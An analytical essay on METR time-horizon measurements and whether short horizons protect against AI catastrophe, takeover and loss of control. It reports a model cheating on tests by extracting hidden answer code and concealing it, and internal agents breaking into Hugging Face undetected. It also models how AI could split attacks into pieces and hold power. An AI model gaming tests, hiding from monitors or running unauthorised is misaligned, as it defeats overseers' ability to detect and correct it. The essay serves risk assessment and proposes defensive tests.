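A simpler version of the reassuring argument assumes that an AI acting without human direction would need to do at least a year of skilled human labour, or 2,000 hours, to kill 100 million people. A model with a two-hour horizon would then fall short by a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings. If horizons double every six months, closing that gap would take about five years.

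Only an enormous breakthrough could close the gap in six months. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, may have been worth about a year of ordinary progress, so it would take five breakthroughs of that size in quick succession. Automated AI research might produce them, but its developers would probably notice something unusual happening.

The argument is weakest where it infers the required time horizon from the total labour. As with METR's thousand mathematics problems, the horizon needs to cover only the longest piece of work that can't be split up. A simultaneous attack on power grids in fifty countries might take many years of labour in total, but each grid could be a separate job for a separate copy of the AI.

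Large projects are often easier to divide than small ones. A team can share a month-long project much more easily than two programmers can share the work of fixing one bug. Dividing the work well is difficult, though, and somebody has to notice when the pieces don't fit together. The time horizon that a catastrophe requires is therefore probably well below 2,000 hours, but nobody knows how far below.

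The 2,000-hour figure also includes only the labour up to the moment of disaster, so it leaves out the work of holding on to power afterwards, which lasting disempowerment requires and one-off damage does not.

### What happened to the forecast

Horizons rose quickly after November 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, twice as long as an OpenAI model released two months before. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

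Mythos Preview's estimated time horizon was longer than METR's upper projection for April, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which was for OpenAI's models, while Mythos Preview is Anthropic's. The result does show that a forecast about one company offers little protection when several are competing. We also can't tell whether Mythos Preview had passed 20 hours, because the interval extends far to either side of that figure.

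When METR added the model to its results page in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tests had few hard problems left. According to a March note by METR (2026), there were about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the tests can't measure the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours.

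METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, closer to the forecast date than any other test of an OpenAI model, but the measured time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

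Under the usual rule, then, OpenAI's model was still below the April projection two months later. However, METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as success would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, but it raised Sol's at least 24-fold.

How to score a stolen answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. An employer who asks for a working program has no use for one. But extracting hidden code is a hacking skill, and a real attacker doesn't have to follow a test's rules, so scoring the theft as failure could understate the danger. Counting it as success could overstate the danger, because a flaw in a test may be much easier to exploit than one in a bank's computers.

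On November 20, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months. The best models have a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. That is twice the ceiling in the 2025 argument, so METR could not use that argument for them.

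The five-year gap in the blunter argument has also shrunk, to about 20 months. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings at 3.6 months each, so it would take until mid-2028. This assumes that growth continues at the same rate. The estimate of that rate is fairly robust, since ErnestScribbler found that different treatments of the human times changed it by less than 10%.

Models still do much worse when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is somewhat reassuring about takeover, because a long campaign would involve many decisions that nobody could check at the time. But an agent might be poor at designing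 research and still good at hiding from a security team.

### Has one of the precursors arrived?

The tenfold speed-up that METR treated as a warning sign in 2025 may be close. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thinks the main reason is probably AI's contribution to the research.

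Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. A model's capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better methods depend on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Using a slightly wider range of 2 to 3 for methods, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

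That estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the overall acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Without the adjustment for easy ideas, the same steps convert 1.3 into a labour speed-up of about 2 times and 3 into one of 16 to 25 times. These figures also assume that AI caused all the acceleration. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them.

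Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic understandably didn't want the evidence to help competitors, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important facts in the debate.

If the speed-up really is about tenfold, it came when the best models had horizons of about a week, which is consistent with METR's view that 20 hours was too short. But it did not require an agent that could run a research programme alone. People still choose most of the directions and give AI the parts it does well. A researcher who hands over hundreds of short jobs can work much faster even if none of the jobs gets longer. This may explain why Naam found that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted.

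### What safety arguments rest on now

Developers now rely less on the argument that their models lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and relies on safeguards instead. AI self-improvement is the only area where OpenAI argues that the models fall below its "High" threshold. The argument from lack of ability has therefore failed first for the abilities most relevant to one-off damage and lasted longest for one that matters mainly to takeover.

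Some inability arguments remain, but they rely less on time horizons. METR used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR also agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR instead based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. A lack of public reports is reasonable evidence about a model that the public can use, but poor evidence about one used only inside the company.

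Other arguments depend on whether developers would catch a misbehaving model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it found that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which is a small group of agents running without human knowledge.

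This was within the six months that METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered, but the two conclusions don't conflict. Unauthorised agents inside a company don't have to earn money or hide from the police, because the company pays for the electricity and chips. They are much closer to the sabotage METR had set aside than to the rogue replication it had judged unlikely. A correct argument based on time horizons can therefore miss a danger that arises in a different way.

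In its June evaluation of Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing things, because this suggested that it would probably catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. About two weeks later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice in time to prevent it. About 60 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the unauthorised group were copies of Sol. The incident considerably weakens METR's argument about monitoring, although OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

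### Why 50% is the wrong success rate

A 50% success rate is a convenient threshold for tracking progress because tests can locate the middle of a success curve more accurately than its ends. But an attacker can often cause large damage with a much lower success rate, and keeping control over people may require a much higher one.

The length of task GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. With the slope calculated earlier, it has a 1% chance of success on a task of about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, and a 99% chance on a task of about 36 seconds. If the horizon works like a half-life instead, the figures are about 18 hours and 2.3 minutes. All four figures use the same 50% horizon and are extrapolations far beyond the data.

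For one-off damage, a 1% chance of success per attempt may be enough. A hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. They would cost $16,800 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network. Failed attempts may alert the defenders, so the true chance could be much lower, but an attacker who can try many targets at once needs only one of them to be careless.

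Ordinary tests will usually miss rare successes. METR now gives a model six runs at each task. A model with a 1% chance of succeeding at a task would fail all six runs 94% of the time, and its results would then look the same as those of a model with no chance of succeeding.

To hold power, by contrast, an AI that could lose everything through one serious mistake needs a success rate well above 99% on its most important decisions. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, explains that current tests cannot measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

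The figure of 300 fits a statistical rule of thumb. If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tests. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so having one person complete each of 300 month-long tasks would cost at least $2.4 million, assuming enough programmers would agree to do it.

We would learn little about permanent rule even from this. The weekly risk of failure calculated earlier for a century in power was one in 50,000. By the same rule of thumb, confirming it would take 150,000 weeks without a failure, or nearly 2,900 years. An AI planning a takeover couldn't test its own reliability in advance either, which might deter a cautious one.

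Still, an AI could hold power without succeeding at 99% of what it tries. Human governments survive failed projects, lost battles and incompetent ministers. An AI regime would only have to avoid mistakes it couldn't recover from, and copies of the AI could check one another's work. A model that fails a fifth of its day-long coding tasks might therefore hold power for longer than that failure rate suggests.

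### How much protection each outcome gets

A short time horizon protects people from some outcomes much more than from others.

| Outcome | Protection from a short horizon | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brief damage through existing access | Almost none | One wrong command can be enough |
| Damage that needs long preparation | Some, if no person is helping | People can plan the work and divide it into short tasks |
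| Active takeover | The most, but not reliable | Agents can pass work to one another, and people may already have handed over control |
| Permanent effects of a single act | Little, once the means exist | Nobody may need to do anything afterwards |
| Passive loss of control | A delay | AI must first be able to replace people, but can do so through short tasks |

A long time horizon removes one obstacle to these outcomes. It doesn't make any of them likely, because the AI would still need a motive, access and a way past the people trying to stop it.

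### Evidence that would be more reassuring

For damage that can be done quickly, the best evidence is about the systems an AI can reach. A power company could list everything its AI agents can change, then have engineers send the most harmful commands they can think of to a copy of the network. If independent safety equipment prevents the damage, it will do so whichever model sends the command, so this evidence, unlike a time horizon, doesn't go out of date when a better model appears. It does go out of date when somebody gives the agents a new permission.

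For damage that needs long preparation, testers should measure how much AI helps people as well as what it can do alone. They could give some teams an AI system and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets through harmless versions of the work. Cyber tests should include defenders who respond, and enough attempts to detect a 1% success rate. Even good results would not cover the physical stages. Evidence that suppliers refuse suspicious orders would be reassuring there, and investigators can test this directly by placing such orders.

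A short time horizon would still be useful evidence against active takeover if testers measured it on the right tasks, such as keeping a secret from people who are looking for it. Testing whether a company can find a hidden group of agents would be more direct. With the company's permission, outsiders could start groups of harmless unauthorised agents without telling the security team. If the team found all 20 groups in such a test, we could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. A real group might hide better than the planted ones, so the company should also check that it can account for all the computing power its chips have supplied. That check doesn't depend on reading the agents' messages or trusting their explanations.

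Whether a single act could have permanent effects depends less on the model than on facts about the world, such as whether any laboratory is close to making mirror bacteria, whether a coup would still need thousands of soldiers to obey, and whether people in different regions have enough seeds and skills to recover without outside help. Developers who worry about corrupted successors can keep clean training data and older models where current models can't alter them. They can also practise rebuilding a model from those copies, since an untested backup is weak evidence that recovery is possible.

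The best test for passive loss of control is to have people take the work back for a while. The hypothetical benefits office could switch off its AI for one week a year and count how many claims the remaining staff decide correctly. If they managed 3,000 of the usual 5,000 a day in the first year and 400 a day ten years later, the office would be losing its ability to choose whether to use the AI, even if the AI had never made a serious mistake. Hospitals and armies could run similar exercises, starting with work where a delay would do little harm. Staff are most likely to be forgetting how to do the job when the AI is working well, but the exercises are expensive and unpopular, so institutions will be tempted to drop them at that point.
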